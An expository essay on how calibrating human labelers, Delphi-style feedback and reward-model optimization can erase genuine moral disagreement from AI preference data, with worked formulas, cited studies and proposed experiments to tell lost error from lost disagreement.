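Labelers can drop out in similar ways. A project may remove Joel for failing a test, or he may quit after a month of low agreement scores, or skip the family letters for easier work. Published agreement figures would rise in each case. But unlike a doctor who volunteers for a survey, Joel may need the money, so he might prefer to stay and give the expected label.

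### When no fact settles the question

Dalkey could distinguish the influence of the median from that of the correct answer only because he knew how many telephones Africa had. Bolger and his colleagues had to wait for the news to learn the correct answers. With the letter to the mother, the only evidence is that the labels have moved closer together. Even if the project learned that the user sent the letter and regretted it, labelers could still disagree about whether the assistant should have written what she asked for.

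The explanation for why Delphi works is also weaker for moral questions, because it assumes that people who keep their answers are closer to the truth. Joel may hold firm on the letter because he has thought hard about it, or because he is stubborn. And since people near the median are the least likely to change their answers, many of those who hold firm on a moral question will simply be in the majority.

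Dalkey thought the method might work for value judgments anyway. He proposed treating a group as if it were estimating a correct answer, provided that people's judgments weren't arbitrary, that the judgments converged after feedback and that similar groups reached similar results. Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, had two groups of UCLA students list and rate what mattered to them in higher education and in the quality of life. The ratings mostly clustered around a single peak, the two groups' ratings correlated highly, and the students converged about as much as people did on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits values as well as facts.

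The evidence supports little more than the claim that the procedure runs smoothly. On factual questions, most of the convergence had come from the median, so we would expect equal convergence on values even if there were no correct answer. The two groups also came from the same university. Two groups of labelers from Boulder would probably agree about many things that would divide them from labelers from Colorado Springs.

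In a footnote to the 1969 report, Dalkey mentions some evidence, without figures, that people converge very little when they say how they personally feel about a question. If he was right, feedback would distort descriptive labeling less than one might fear, at least while labelers remember that the project wants their own opinion. Seeing an agreement score on their screen gives them reason to think it wants agreement instead.

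Researchers in the medical studies don't have an answer key either, but they have a better reason to want agreement. Trials that measure different outcomes are hard to compare, so a single list is useful even to a doctor who would have chosen a slightly different one. A company writing a prescriptive guideline similarly needs a single rule, and could sensibly use a Delphi study to choose it. Doctors also have good reason to defer to patients about what matters to patients. Joel has no similar reason to defer to Ruth about what a daughter owes her mother, though if Ruth had been through an estrangement herself, she might know something about such letters that he doesn't.

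### Looking for disagreement on purpose

The Delphi method doesn't require consensus. In their handbook *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) define it, without mentioning agreement, as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem. In one chapter, Turoff describes the policy Delphi, a version designed to bring out the strongest opposing positions on a question and the arguments for each.

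In a policy Delphi, participants suggest options and rate them, often scoring desirability and feasibility separately, and also rate the arguments for and against. The organizers look for items that split the participants into two camps, and use the next round to find out why. For the letter, the options might be to write it, to offer a milder draft or to refuse. Participants could then rate claims such as "the user will probably regret this" and "an adult may end a relationship in any words she likes". If Ruth and Joel give the first claim the same rating and differ only on the second, more facts about the user are unlikely to resolve their disagreement. This process takes far too long for a million comparisons, but a project could use it for the few dozen kinds of request its labelers disagree about most.

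In *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, an editorial for intensive care doctors, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) warn that poorly reported Delphi studies can produce "a false consensus that carries normative weight it has not earned". They argue that when an item in an ordinary Delphi study still divides experts after several rounds, researchers should report the disagreement as carefully as they report agreement, because it often reflects a real dispute.

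Nasa and colleagues list biases and recommendations but present no new data. Disagreement that survives several rounds of feedback is harder to dismiss as a slip than disagreement in the first round, although a badly worded item can also divide people round after round. Repeated feedback doesn't make agreement more trustworthy in the same way, because the experiments with false feedback show that people can converge on an answer that nobody in the group gave.

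## How a reward model turns labels into one preference

Suppose 100 uncalibrated labelers compare the two answers to the daughter. Sixty prefer the milder draft and 40 prefer the harsh letter. The project keeps all 100 labels, so its data still contain the disagreement. Whether the assistant's behavior reflects that disagreement depends on what the reward model learns from the labels and how hard the developer trains the assistant to score well.

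### From labels to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and a strength e^r. The probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

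Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^(r_A) gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Adding ten points to both scores therefore does not change the result.

Training looks for the scores that make the stored labels as probable as possible. Let q be the share of labelers who preferred A, d the gap r_A − r_B, and P the probability that the model gives to A. The average log-probability of a label is then q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P). Its slope with respect to d is q − P, which is zero when P equals q. The best gap is therefore

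d = ln(q / (1 − q)).

For the 60/40 split, the gap in favor of the milder draft is ln 1.5, or 0.41. If calibration turned the split into 95/5, the gap would be ln 19, or 2.94, about seven times as large.

So one score per answer can record how the labels split, but not why. A gap of 0.41 could mean that 60 people firmly prefer the milder draft and 40 firmly prefer the harsh letter. It could also mean that all 100 see almost no difference and would each pick the milder draft 60 percent of the time.

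### What optimization adds

The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the assistant can drift toward strange text that happens to score well. The penalty is a strength b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

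Suppose the assistant can give only the two answers to the daughter, and they start out equally likely. If p is the probability of the milder draft (A) after training, the training maximizes

p r_A + (1 − p) r_B − b [p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)].

Setting the slope to zero gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = (r_A − r_B) / b. Since the score gap r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the label odds, the trained odds are the label odds raised to the power 1/b.

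| Penalty strength b | Milder draft, after 60/40 labels | Milder draft, after 95/5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.99% |

With no penalty, the assistant always gives the majority's answer, however small the majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates this with a 51/49 split, where it happens even if the reward model is accurate.

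A developer can therefore get a one-sided assistant even when the labels preserve all of the labelers' disagreement. In this example, calibration raises the probability of the milder draft by 35 percentage points when b is 1, but by less than two points when b is 0.1.

Under strong optimization, the assistant's behavior depends mostly on which answer has the majority, so calibration does the most damage if it reverses the majority. Suppose a senior labeler who favors the harsh letter sets the standard, and 95 of the 100 labels end up favoring that letter. With b at 0.1, the assistant would go from writing the milder draft 98 percent of the time to almost never writing it.

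In real training, an assistant can write countless answers, and developers may stop before it reaches the best balance of score and penalty. The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrote the milder draft only 20 percent of the time, training on the 60/40 labels with b at 1 would raise that to 27 percent, not 60. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different penalty that would make the assistant's answers match the proportions the reward model implies.

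Matching the labels isn't obviously desirable, however. Two in five users who sent the daughter's request would get the harsh letter by chance, whatever their circumstances. The assistant would also reproduce mistakes. If 5 percent of labelers clicked the wrong button when comparing answers about insulin, it would encourage 5 percent of users to stop taking theirs. Strong optimization suppresses such mistakes, which is a good reason to use it. But it also suppresses minority moral views, because objections and misclicks affect the gap in scores in the same way.

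### How reward models score divided pairs

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits every split exactly. A real reward model trains on pairs with only a few labels each, then has to predict scores for unseen answers from their text. Zhang and colleagues tested how real reward models handle disagreement on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where they had found divided labels on 39 and 24 percent of pairs, respectively. Four people compared the answers in each MultiPref pair, while three to five people scored each HelpSteer2 answer from 1 to 5.

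The researchers first read samples of the divided pairs to find out what people disagreed about. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
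| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

The last three causes are the most likely to involve morals. In MultiPref, they account for 20 to 41 percent of divided pairs, depending on how much they overlap. That is 8 to 16 percent of all pairs, compared with about 1 percent in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains much of the difference.

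These estimates are rough because the samples contained at most 150 pairs from each dataset and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes. Two refusals may differ in tone without raising any moral question, but a labeler might prefer a longer answer for a moral reason, such as thinking that the user deserves a warning it includes.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when labelers agreed on a winner, and 0.86 points apart when most of them called it a tie. The average gap was 1.22 for pairs that divided labelers, and it rose to 1.34 when labelers strongly preferred opposite answers. The gap was therefore somewhat smaller when labelers disagreed than when they agreed, but under strong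 disagreement it was closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

Training on every individual label made the MultiPref reward model less decisive in general, lowering its average probability for the winner of an agreed pair from 0.79 to 0.67, but its scores still didn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a model rates a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing would give 0.5, and every reward model with a single score per answer got between 0.40 and 0.49.

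A project could thus keep Joel's label and still end up with a reward model that gives no sign of disagreement about the letter.

### Five ways to combine the same ratings

A project that collects several ratings per item also has to decide how to combine them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested whether this choice affects the finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers that an AI model without safety filters had written to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity and four other qualities on five-point scales. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed about 85 percent of the time.

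The researchers made five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven small models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model but still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
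|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each item | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each item | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each item | −0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting weakens alignment by suppressing minority views.

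A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the training sets differed in size. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 items, about three times as many ratings as a set with one per item. If people agreed on about 15 percent of items, the unanimous set had only around 260 items. The extended version of the paper (2025) notes that requiring consensus leaves fewer examples, but the experiment didn't adjust for this.

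The result for averaging also counts against the researchers' interpretation. An average doesn't show who disagreed or how many did, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done worse because three raters using a five-point scale often don't produce a majority. If they rate an answer 2, 3 and 5, the average rounds to 3, while the voting method picks one of the three ratings at random. That would explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating.

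A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that a model represents the people who disagreed, because the model could get that score by following the majority more reliably. The score depends on how GPT-4o-mini judges toxicity. The researchers checked its judgments against those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85 percent agreement. The participants read definitions and then rated alone, so the experiment didn't directly test group discussion.

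Another of the team's experiments is better evidence that differences between labelers affect the finished model. It used equal numbers of ratings from the groups it compared. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. These effects are small, but a screening test that changed the mix of labelers could have a similar effect.

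### Reward models that represent disagreement

The simplest alternative to a majority label is a soft label, which records the share of votes each option received. In the example, the label would be 0.6 for the milder draft. Muhumuza and colleagues found that soft labels made a hate speech classifier only modestly less confident in its errors.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried soft labels on replies to people in emotional distress in *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*. Two to four experts had labeled each of about 17,000 replies. The researchers trained several preference models on these labels and used the models to adjust a chatbot. Their own method treats a reply's few labels as a small sample of wider opinion and adjusts them using patterns across the whole dataset.

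Human raters then judged 100 replies, imagining themselves as the person asking for help. One question was how many people would find the reply helpful, from 1 (nobody) to 5 (everybody). The original chatbot averaged 2.69, compared with 2.76 after training with majority labels, 2.75 with soft labels and 2.78 with the researchers' method. These differences are tiny, and even a large improvement wouldn't have meant that the chatbot represented minority views better, because the aim was to produce replies that few people would object to.

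Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version, by Zhang and colleagues, predicts the average and variance of a bell curve and treats each labeler's score as a random draw from it. The labeler calls two answers a tie if their scores differ by less than 0.5, slightly prefers the higher-scoring one if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and strongly prefers it if they differ by more.

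Suppose the average difference between the harsh letter and the milder draft is zero. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.2, about 99 percent of labelers call it a tie. If it is 2, only 20 percent do, while 23 percent strongly prefer the harsh letter and 23 percent the milder draft. An ordinary reward model would give the two answers equal scores in both cases.

These models were better at spotting divided pairs. The version with averages and variances reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance. Another version, which predicts how many people will give each of the five possible scores, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The first version still predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as ordinary reward models did. But a project that relied on either version to find contested items would miss many of them.

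A different approach is to model each person separately. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this by correcting a shared reward model for how each rater uses the scale:

rating = slope × shared score + offset + remainder

The offset measures how high a person tends to rate, and the slope measures how much their ratings spread out. A handful of ratings gives an unreliable estimate, so the method pulls each person's estimates toward the average. It keeps a fraction τ² / (τ² + V) of the person's difference from the average, where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty in that person's estimate. For example, Joel's ratings might suggest that he scores harm 12 points lower than average. If τ² is 100 and V is 50, the method keeps two thirds of that difference and uses an offset of −8.

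Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM, where it reduced the typical error in predicting their scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100, or by 8.58 percent. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.66 percent. Most of the improvement in PRISM came from the offsets. The method requires a record of who gave each rating and works only with about five or more ratings per person. It made predictions worse for 28.1 percent of the people in PRISM. Raj warns that it pulls estimates most strongly toward the average for people with few ratings, which could erase real differences if minorities have contributed fewer ratings.

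This correction can represent some moral differences, such as a stricter view of harm. If the shared model gives the harsh letter a harm rating of 52, Joel's predicted rating would be 44, and Ruth's would be 60 if her offset is +8. With a cutoff of 50, Ruth would call the letter harmful and Joel would not.

But the correction can't represent a disagreement about which of two answers is better. Raj proves that it gives everyone the same ranking of the answers as long as the slopes are positive. If the shared model ranks the milder draft above the harsh letter, the method predicts that Joel does too. In PRISM, it correctly predicted which answer a person preferred 68.3 percent of the time, exactly as often as the uncorrected model.

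### Disagreement missing from the stored labels

None of these methods can recover disagreement that calibration removed before the project stored the labels. Suppose two projects each have 95 labels for the milder draft and five for the harsh letter. In the first project, labelers were split 60/40 until some changed their labels after a meeting. In the second, they were split 95/5 from the start. The two label files are identical, so a training method that uses only the file will produce the same reward model for both projects.

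More sophisticated methods don't avoid this problem. A soft label would be 0.95 in either project. A distributional reward model would learn that few people prefer the harsh letter. If calibration had made all the labelers equally strict, PEBS would estimate a τ² near zero and treat each of them as the average rater. That would describe the labels accurately, but the labelers' own standards could still differ.

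The project would need other information, such as labels collected before the meeting. If it hadn't kept any, it might use another AI model to estimate how people would have split.

### Asking a model where people disagree

AI models that compare answers don't seem to detect disagreement among labelers on their own. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 74 percent of MultiPref pairs where labelers disagreed and 73 percent of pairs where they agreed. When the disagreement was about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favored the answer that complied 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. A project that replaced labelers with this judge would start with one-sided labels.

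Asking a model directly to predict disagreement might work better. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, gave models the original labeling guidelines and asked what percentage of people would choose a given label. They used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base models. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

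On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models made better predictions in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Making them think longer rarely helped. But ordinary chat models usually did better when the researchers told them to reason step by step before answering, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem.

To find out why, Ni and colleagues read the models' explanations for 40 items on which the two types' predictions differed. In 85 percent of cases, the reasoning model's explanation focused on the guideline, with the assumption that everyone would apply it the same way. The chat model's explanations focused more on people's different backgrounds. A reasoning model given a safety guideline might therefore predict what calibrated labelers would say about the harsh letter, even if the project's goal was to predict what they thought before calibration.

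The chat models weren't good at this either. On the most divisive items, the minority was always between a third and a half, so answering "50 percent" every time would have been off by at most 17 points. Across the five datasets, both types of model were off by 19 to 29 points on average. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. But Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) also report in *Learning Who Disagrees* that language models fail to recover the structure of human disagreement, even with step-by-step reasoning.

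Ni and colleagues also trained small models on thousands of items with repeated human labels, and these often predicted disagreement better than large models did. For hate speech, the best small model had a correlation of 0.55 between predicted and actual disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. For preferences between chatbot answers, however, the small models' correlations were close to zero, so they barely predicted which pairs would divide people. To train such a model for its own items, a project would need several labels per item from people it hadn't yet calibrated.

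## How to tell lost error from lost moral disagreement

Suppose that after a team calibrates its labelers, two of them disagree on 12 percent of items, down from 30 percent. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labeling, warns that higher agreement can mean less arbitrary variation or a loss of meaningful variation.

Agreement can also change for reasons unrelated to calibration. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), labelers reached a kappa of 0.98 on tweets they had all judged within a minute of each other. On tweets judged more than a day apart, kappa was 0.33 lower. A team that starts calibration and tightens its schedule in the same week could easily credit calibration for a rise in agreement that came from the new schedule.

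Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one forced choice per person can't reveal why people disagree, no matter how many people are asked. If labelers split evenly over the two replies to the daughter, half may firmly prefer each reply, everyone may be wavering, or everyone may think neither reply is better and pick one at random. A second answer from the same person can distinguish firm views from the other two cases, and a "neither" option can reveal when people think neither reply is better.

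### Asking the same labeler twice

Let D be the probability that two labelers label an item differently, and q the probability that one labeler labels it differently on two occasions. Assume that each labeler has one settled answer, that all labelers are equally likely to record a different answer by mistake, and that these errors are independent.

Two labelers with the same settled answer then differ with probability q, and two with opposite settled answers differ with probability 1 − q. If s is the share of pairs with opposite settled answers, then

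D = (1 − s)q + s(1 − q), so s = (D − q) / (1 − 2q).

Suppose D is 0.30 and q is 0.10 before calibration. Stable disagreement is then 0.20 / 0.80, or 25 percent. If calibration lowers D to 0.12 and q to 0.08, stable disagreement falls to 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5 percent.

Most of the lost disagreement was therefore not random error. If stable disagreement had stayed at 25 percent, the improvement in q would have lowered D only from 0.30 to 0.29, and eliminating random error entirely would have lowered it only to 0.25.

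The assumptions behind this estimate can fail. A labeler who remembers her first answer and repeats it makes q too low, which makes stable disagreement look too high. A labeler who reconsiders and sincerely changes her mind is counted as having made an error. People may also have only a leaning rather than a settled answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the simple difference D − q still measures steady differences between labelers in that case, provided that a person's two answers are independent given that leaning. In the example, D − q falls from 0.20 to 0.04, which supports the same conclusion.

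But a steady difference isn't necessarily a moral one, since a labeler who always misreads "harmful" in the same way will also give the same answer twice. The retest can show that calibration removed something other than random error, but we need other evidence to find out what it was.

### How consistent labelers are

In a systematic review, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found that researchers rarely report how well labelers agree with themselves (*Consistency is Key*, 2023). Self-agreement can't be calculated for the most widely used RLHF datasets because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person rarely rates the same answer twice.

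The best figures on moral questions come from two studies of kidney allocation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did much the same with 404 people over three to five sessions.

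Both studies report how often people gave an answer other than their usual one. If that happens with probability e, two answers from the same person differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is nearly 2e when e is small. The table shows the converted figures for the kidney studies. These figures are somewhat too high if some people are much less consistent than others.

| What people judged again | Departures from usual answer | Two answers differ (q) |
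|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients, uncontroversial pairs (Boerstler and colleagues, second study) | 0.4–1% | about 1–2% |
| Kidney patients, controversial pairs (same study) | 12–14% | about 21–24% |
| Kidney patients, easy and hard pairs (Keswani and colleagues) | 6–20% | about 11–32% |
| Two chatbot answers, three days later (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | not measured | 32% |

The last row comes from only ten people and 75 comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), by contrast, labelers who saw a pair of answers again in reverse order moved their ratings by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The single annotator in *Correction as Annotation* (2026) matched their own earlier decisions on Latin grammar 99 to 100 percent of the time, though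 the texts were full of stock phrases.

The changes in the kidney studies don't seem to be accidental clicks. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials, even on controversial pairs.

Moral disagreement can still be mostly stable when individuals waver this much. In one controversial pair, Patient A would gain 25 years of life but could work only 10 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours and had waited longer. People chose A 63 percent of the time, so two people would disagree about 47 percent of the time. With q at 0.24, the formula gives a stable disagreement rate of about 43 percent.

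Other labels are much less steady. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues had 25 people identify social influence techniques, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person labeled the same 30 texts before and after the main work. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 between a person's two rounds and about 0.32 between different people. Labelers were only somewhat more consistent with themselves than with each other, though some of the changes may reflect what they learned in between.

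Retesting every item would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) discusses giving labelers some items twice and basing part of their pay on how often their answers match. But this would give labelers a reason to memorize their answers, and q would then no longer measure error.

Labelers who secretly use an AI model can also look unusually consistent. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert's repeated readings of three Sumerian myths with those of AI models. Months later, the expert divided the text in much the same places but labeled the parts differently. Shvets suggests that when labels are as stable as the divisions, a model may have produced them.

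### What the guideline says and what the labeler thinks

After calibration, a project could ask Joel two questions about the letter: "Does the guideline count this as harmful?" and "Would you call it harmful yourself?" Röttger and colleagues asked separate groups similar questions about hate speech, so nobody answered both.

Suppose 60 percent of labelers privately called the letter harmful before calibration, and 95 percent officially label it harmful afterwards. If 95 percent also say that it is harmful under the guideline, but only 62 percent would call it harmful themselves, the labelers are applying a rule or complying with their colleagues. If 93 percent would now call it harmful themselves, most of those who disagreed have probably changed their minds.

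The second question is useful only if labelers can answer honestly. An outside researcher should collect the answers and keep them from whoever assigns the work. The researcher should also ask what the labeler thinks today, because some of the jurors surveyed by Waters and Hans may have reported the view they held before deliberations. Even then, a labeler who has defended a label in a meeting may come to believe it is right, so it is worth asking again a month later.

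In the closest existing study, which tested sentence logic rather than moral questions, four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another for 500 pairs and explained their labels. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the results in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower.

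A label can look like an error when compared with the consensus even though the labeler still stands by it. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous. A safety project could use the same method. It could show Joel his old reason for accepting the letter, unsigned and mixed with other people's reasons, and ask whether it makes sense to him.

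### Separate panels

A project could divide its labelers at random into several panels, calibrate each panel separately, and have every panel label the same items, since agreement within one panel doesn't show what another would have decided.

Suppose 60 percent of the pool would call the letter harmful, and each panel of five adopts the view most of its members started with. About 68 percent of panels would then label it "harmful" and 32 percent "acceptable". Calibration would end all disagreement within panels, but labelers from different panels would still disagree 43 percent of the time, down from 48 percent. If calibration had only corrected misreadings of a clear rule, all the panels should have ended up with the same label.

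Every panel should judge every item, unlike the grant panels that Pier and colleagues studied, which discussed only applications their own reviewers had scored well. The panels also need different leaders, because panels that learn the same official answer from the same trainer will agree whether or not anyone has changed their mind. Disagreement between panels is therefore better evidence than agreement.

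### Whether moral values still predict labels

A project could also measure labelers' moral views first, then randomly assign some of them to calibration. If calibration removes only random error, labelers' moral views should predict their labels at least as well as before.

Suppose 80 percent of people who think a child always owes a parent some gentleness would call the letter harmful, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. If people record the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, the recorded figures become 77 and 32 percent, so the gap shrinks from 50 to 45 points. Calibration that removes the errors should restore the 50-point gap. If the gap falls to 10 points among calibrated labelers but stays at 45 in the control group, the calibrated labels no longer reflect what divides people about the letter.

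The questionnaire has to measure values that predict labels in the control group. Otherwise, the test can't show that calibration weakened the link between values and labels. General questions about care or purity predicted labels only weakly in earlier studies, and *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation comes from how individuals react to particular items, not from measured traits.

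In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group labels by the values behind them, using labelers' written reasons, a standard list of values, or labelers' backgrounds. For the letter, written reasons are probably the most useful. Ruth would mention the mother and Joel would mention the daughter's right to choose, while a misreading would often be obvious from the explanation. The project should collect these reasons before the meeting, because afterwards labelers may repeat arguments they heard there.

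### One experiment that combines them

A single experiment could apply all four tests. It might have 240 people with varied moral views label 60 items, 30 of them contested like the letter and 30 plain or factual. Everyone would read the same guideline, which would define the scale but ask labelers to use their own judgment on borderline cases.

1. Before calibration, everyone answers questions about the values at stake, labels all the items privately and gives a short reason for each label.
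2. The researchers randomly divide people into three groups of 80. One group practices on unrelated items, and another discusses only the scale and the facts. The third discusses contested items and tries to agree, in 16 panels of five with different leaders.
3. Everyone gives official labels, then labels the same items again a week later.
4. A month later, an outside team asks everyone what the guideline says about each item and what they think themselves.

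If each item takes two minutes per round, the four rounds of labeling take eight hours per person. A two-hour session brings the total to ten hours. At $20 an hour, labelers would cost $48,000, about a tenth of the contract in Lambert's example. The panel leaders and researchers would cost extra.

The main comparison is between the third group's official labels and those of the control group, which practiced on unrelated items. The second group shows how much of any difference comes from learning the scale and the facts.

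| Official labels on contested items, compared with the control group | Private judgments a month later | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About as divided | About as divided | Calibration did not remove the moral disagreement, so the charge fails |
| Much less divided | About as divided | The charge is right if the project presents the labels as opinions |
| Much less divided | Much less divided, with the same result across panels | Labelers changed their minds, which counts against the charge |
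| Much less divided | Less divided within panels, but different across panels | Labelers agree sincerely, but the result depends on their panel |

If the second row reflects lost moral disagreement, labelers' values should predict their private judgments but no longer their official labels. The official labels should also be much less divided than those of the group that learned only the scale and the facts. Otherwise, calibration may just have corrected consistent misreadings.

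People in the same panel influence one another, so the 80 people in the experiment's third group provide little more information than 16 independent observations. With 80 labelers, the 25 percent figure for stable disagreement on any one item would also have a margin of error of around 15 percentage points, so the researchers would have to rely mainly on averages across the 30 contested items.

Sixty items are also far too few to train a reward model. To test whether a reward model learns the agreement as consensus, labelers from each group would have to label thousands more answers. The researchers could then train models that predict a spread of opinion and compare those predictions with the private judgments.

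### What projects could do differently

The simplest change is to store the labels people give before any discussion. Storage costs almost nothing, and projects that run a pilot already have some of these labels. But a project that wants an independent first label for every item it discusses has to pay for another round of work. The stored labels show what people first thought, but they will also contain slips, so they aren't necessarily better training data.

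Projects could also calibrate labelers on the scale and the facts but not on contested values. Markiewicz and colleagues answered labelers' questions about the task in a calibration session but used no texts as examples, to avoid influencing particular judgments. Agreement between labelers barely changed afterwards (alpha went from 0.319 to 0.327), although they became more confident. The labelers may have had no misunderstandings to correct, or a session without examples may teach very little. Clear-cut examples, such as the advice to stop taking insulin, might be a good compromise.

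Someone still has to decide which disagreements are about values. Kraus and Kroll suggest running a small pilot and asking whether clearer instructions would resolve the disagreement or whether the task depends on personal judgment. But clearer instructions can resolve almost any disagreement by favoring one side. Telling labelers that "harmful" includes hurt feelings clarifies the scale, but it also largely decides the case of the letter. The project could ask labelers separately whether the letter would hurt the mother and whether the assistant should write it, and calibrate only the first answer, though this would require two judgments per item instead of one.

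An "underdetermined" label would let people say that an item can't be settled. RuleSafe-VL has one for missing facts, but Ruth and Joel would need a different option to say that they know the facts and find neither reply better. People vary in how often they use such options. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent across annotators, and those who chose more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some may have been avoiding hard choices. A project can ask people to give a reason whenever they use the label, but that takes time.

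Publishing individual labels lets outsiders look for patterns in who disagreed. Xu and colleagues recommend this, along with better records of how projects recruit and train labelers. They concede that preserving disagreement costs more. A project that collects one label per item would have to pay for several. Publishing labels can also compromise privacy, because a labeler's answers about religion or abortion can reveal a lot about them even without a name. Labelers who expect their answers to be published may hide unpopular views.

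Finally, a project should record who decided each contested rule, when, and which alternatives they rejected. If a senior labeler decided that harsh letters to parents are harmful, anyone using the data could then see that this was one person's decision, not a finding about public opinion. The record takes little time to write, but it could expose the person named to complaints or harassment. Naming a role or team instead would reduce that risk but make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

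### The case for strict calibration

A company may have good reasons to want uniform labels on moral questions. People in the kidney studies gave different answers to the same hard question on different days. If an assistant learns from such labels, how it handles the daughter's request may depend partly on who labeled similar letters and when. A strict rule makes the assistant more likely to treat two users with the same request the same way.

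Safety is a stronger reason. No developer should let an assistant help some users override a reactor's safety systems because a few labelers, like one PluriHarms rater, saw no harm in the request. Some items will also be hard to classify as dangerous or merely contested, and for those a developer may reasonably prefer an overly strict rule to one that each labeler interprets differently.

Strict calibration can also improve accountability, because critics can challenge a written rule more easily than the combined opinions of 40 contractors whom no user chose. Joel's and Ruth's views of what a daughter owes her mother don't give either of them a special right to decide how an assistant treats other families.

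These are good arguments for training the assistant on one rule, especially where mistakes could be dangerous. But the company can do that without deleting Joel's original label or describing the final labels as what people prefer. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling but also records dissenting opinions. A project could likewise train on "harmful" and keep Joel's "acceptable", with his reason, for whoever next reviews the rule.
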